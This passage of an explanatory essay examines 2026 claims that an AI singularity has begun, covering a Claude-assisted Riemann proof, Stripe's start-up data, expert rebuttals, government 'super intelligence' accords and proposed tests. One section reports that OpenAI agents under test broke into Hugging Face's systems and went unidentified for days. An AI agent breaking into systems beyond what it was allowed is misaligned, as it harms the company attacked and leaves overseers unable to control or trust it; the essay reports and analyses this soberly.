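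*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but said nobody fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay.

This looks like the closest thing so far to Vinge's event horizon, because people know that the result is true but can't follow why. The four-colour theorem is a partial precedent. Two mathematicians proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked far more cases than anyone could check by hand. But they had devised the method and understood it, while Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Still, only the method is mysterious. Mathematicians have understood the question since 1859, and many expected this answer.

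The proof is weaker evidence for Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes one user's answer that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another's that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun is right that a machine can produce one brilliant result without surpassing people at nearly everything. His examples have less bearing on an intelligence explosion, because a machine wouldn't need to drive a car to design a better machine.

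### What Stripe's figures show

The Collisons wrote that they had simply noticed a large change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies. Stripe told *Fortune* that the number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for setting up American corporations, had more than doubled. It also said that new sign-ups were up 50% on the year before, the biggest jump it had ever seen, and that the typical new business of 2026 was earning 50% more than the typical one of 2025 had at the same stage.

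The third figure is the most interesting, because we would expect the typical newcomer to earn less if AI had only led thousands of people to start hobby businesses. But it measures revenue rather than profit, and a start-up that resells the work of an AI model may pay much of its income to the model's owner.

Stripe's data also cover an unusual part of the economy. The company handled $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, which it compares to about 1.6% of world GDP, and it is popular with software start-ups. Census data show a less dramatic change. The Nasdaq Economic Institute found that one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had stayed roughly flat.

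FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* mocks the letter for stating vague ideas with complete certainty. That is a little unfair to people who called their own term fuzzy and named a trend that others can check. But the trend doesn't justify the word "singularity". A new tool that made it cheap to start a business would produce the same jump, and growth could then return to its normal rate from a higher level.

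### Has AI slipped out of control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. James Barrat, who had uncovered Good's change of mind about the intelligence explosion, told Business Insider that Altman was right about the singularity because AI had already "slipped from our control". Although they agreed on the word, Barrat feared a disaster, while Altman looked forward to something "awesome for the world".

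The break-in is poor evidence for either of them. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would also set its own goals and keep itself going. These agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetent security and told Live Science that isolating risky software is routine.

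TechCentral adds that OpenAI took days to work out that the agents were its own, so the ability to switch them off was of no use until then. This is a serious failure of oversight, but software can escape its makers' control without being intelligent. In 1988 a student's program spread across the early internet much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers.

The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they seem to have comes from people. In an article published by the University of Sydney, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that models don't rewrite their own internal settings as they work, and that a person starts every round of training or engineering that improves them.

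These points count against the idea that machines have begun to pursue their own plans, but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's machine needs only the ability to design a better one, and a company could direct it to do so. If each round took a week and a person spent a minute approving it, the approval would hardly slow the process.

### Why most of the researchers said no

Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman". He pointed out that Altman himself expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell is right if the singularity means that machines have taken over improving machines. Altman could answer that his gradual singularity doesn't require this yet, but his announcement would then be much less dramatic than many listeners thought.

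Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, made the same distinction: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Someone who uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change could reasonably disagree with him.

Nick Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his description of a traveller who crosses the event horizon and is cut off forever, although "everything still seems the same as before". The physics is right for a large enough black hole. If the comparison holds, though, Altman can't know that we have crossed the horizon, and no one can rule it out by pointing to ordinary life.

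Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because today's systems don't keep learning from experience, a claim we can check. He compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Developers can partly make up for this by giving a system notes from earlier work, or by training the next model on what the last one did. Both methods are clumsier than remembering what went wrong last week, as a human researcher can.

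The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. That was fair in the summer, but Clark offered a definition in October. Marcus also observed that people can still switch the systems off, and that some employers that boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again. He doubts that our descendants will place the singularity in this decade.

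Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks that AI should do as well as the best human experts before it counts as AGI. They include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and making a Nobel-quality discovery. The Riemann proof is a strong candidate for the mathematical equivalent of a Nobel-quality discovery, but it doesn't show that AI can write an Oscar-quality screenplay.

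Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious machines as "made up". In March he had said he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. The two statements are compatible, since a machine could match people at most intellectual work without starting runaway improvement. Commercial interest doesn't easily explain his doubts, since Nvidia sells the chips AI depends on.

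### "Super intelligence" in government

The American government adopted similar language that autumn. On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

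A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

Common Dreams remarks that Trump uses "super intelligence" as another word for AI in general, so the difference in names matters less than it seems. The titles aren't evidence that either government thinks machines have surpassed people, but they could cause trouble in legislation. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, which would cover ChatGPT in Trump's sense of the word, but in Bostrom's sense would cover something that probably doesn't exist yet.

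In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated AI research begins to compound faster than institutions can track it. Their wording is more useful than "the singularity has begun" because it describes an event that someone could look for.

### How could we tell?

Each meaning of the singularity needs its own test, because a fast but ordinary technology can produce many of the same headlines:

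| Meaning | A fast technology could also produce | A singularity should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | A jump in new firms, software or papers | Growth rates that keep rising for years in many fields, including slow ones such as medicine |
| Event horizon | Surprises that experts can explain afterwards | Short-range forecasts that keep getting worse, and important results that still baffle experts after years of study |
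| Intelligence explosion | Tools that make AI researchers more productive | AI progress that keeps speeding up with no extra staff or chips |

Clark's claim about science is fairly easy to test. If he is right, the number of useful results per researcher should start to rise after its long fall. We could count the medicines that pass their final trials, or measure the energy a battery stores per dollar. Clinical trials are slow, so the medicine figures may not change much before about 2030. If research speeds up only in mathematics and programming, AI will have transformed two fields that suit it unusually well.

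To test the event horizon claim, forecasters could answer several hundred questions each January about the year ahead and compare their scores over time. If AI is just a fast-moving technology, they should make mistakes and then adjust. Beyond an event horizon, their forecasts would keep getting worse even with AI to help them. The Riemann proof is a smaller test of the same kind. Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. If he succeeds within a few years, that will show the proof was hard to follow but not beyond human understanding.

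Even a steady fall in the time between new models would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, because companies decide for themselves what to call a new model. Shivam, citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model and 73 to the one after. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been about 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many models would have appeared within seven weeks. Instead, the gap in 2026 averaged about 60 days.

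Better evidence would come from the companies' records. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told TechCentral that outsiders will depend on what the companies disclose. A standards body that Hassabis has proposed would test leading models before release, but it wouldn't report how much of each model the previous one had built. To find out, it would have to ask developers how many hours of human work and how much computing power went into each generation. These records should become interesting by March 2028, the date in Altman's forecast. If AI is doing a large part of OpenAI's research by then and progress still speeds up only when the company adds people or chips, no intelligence explosion will be under way there.
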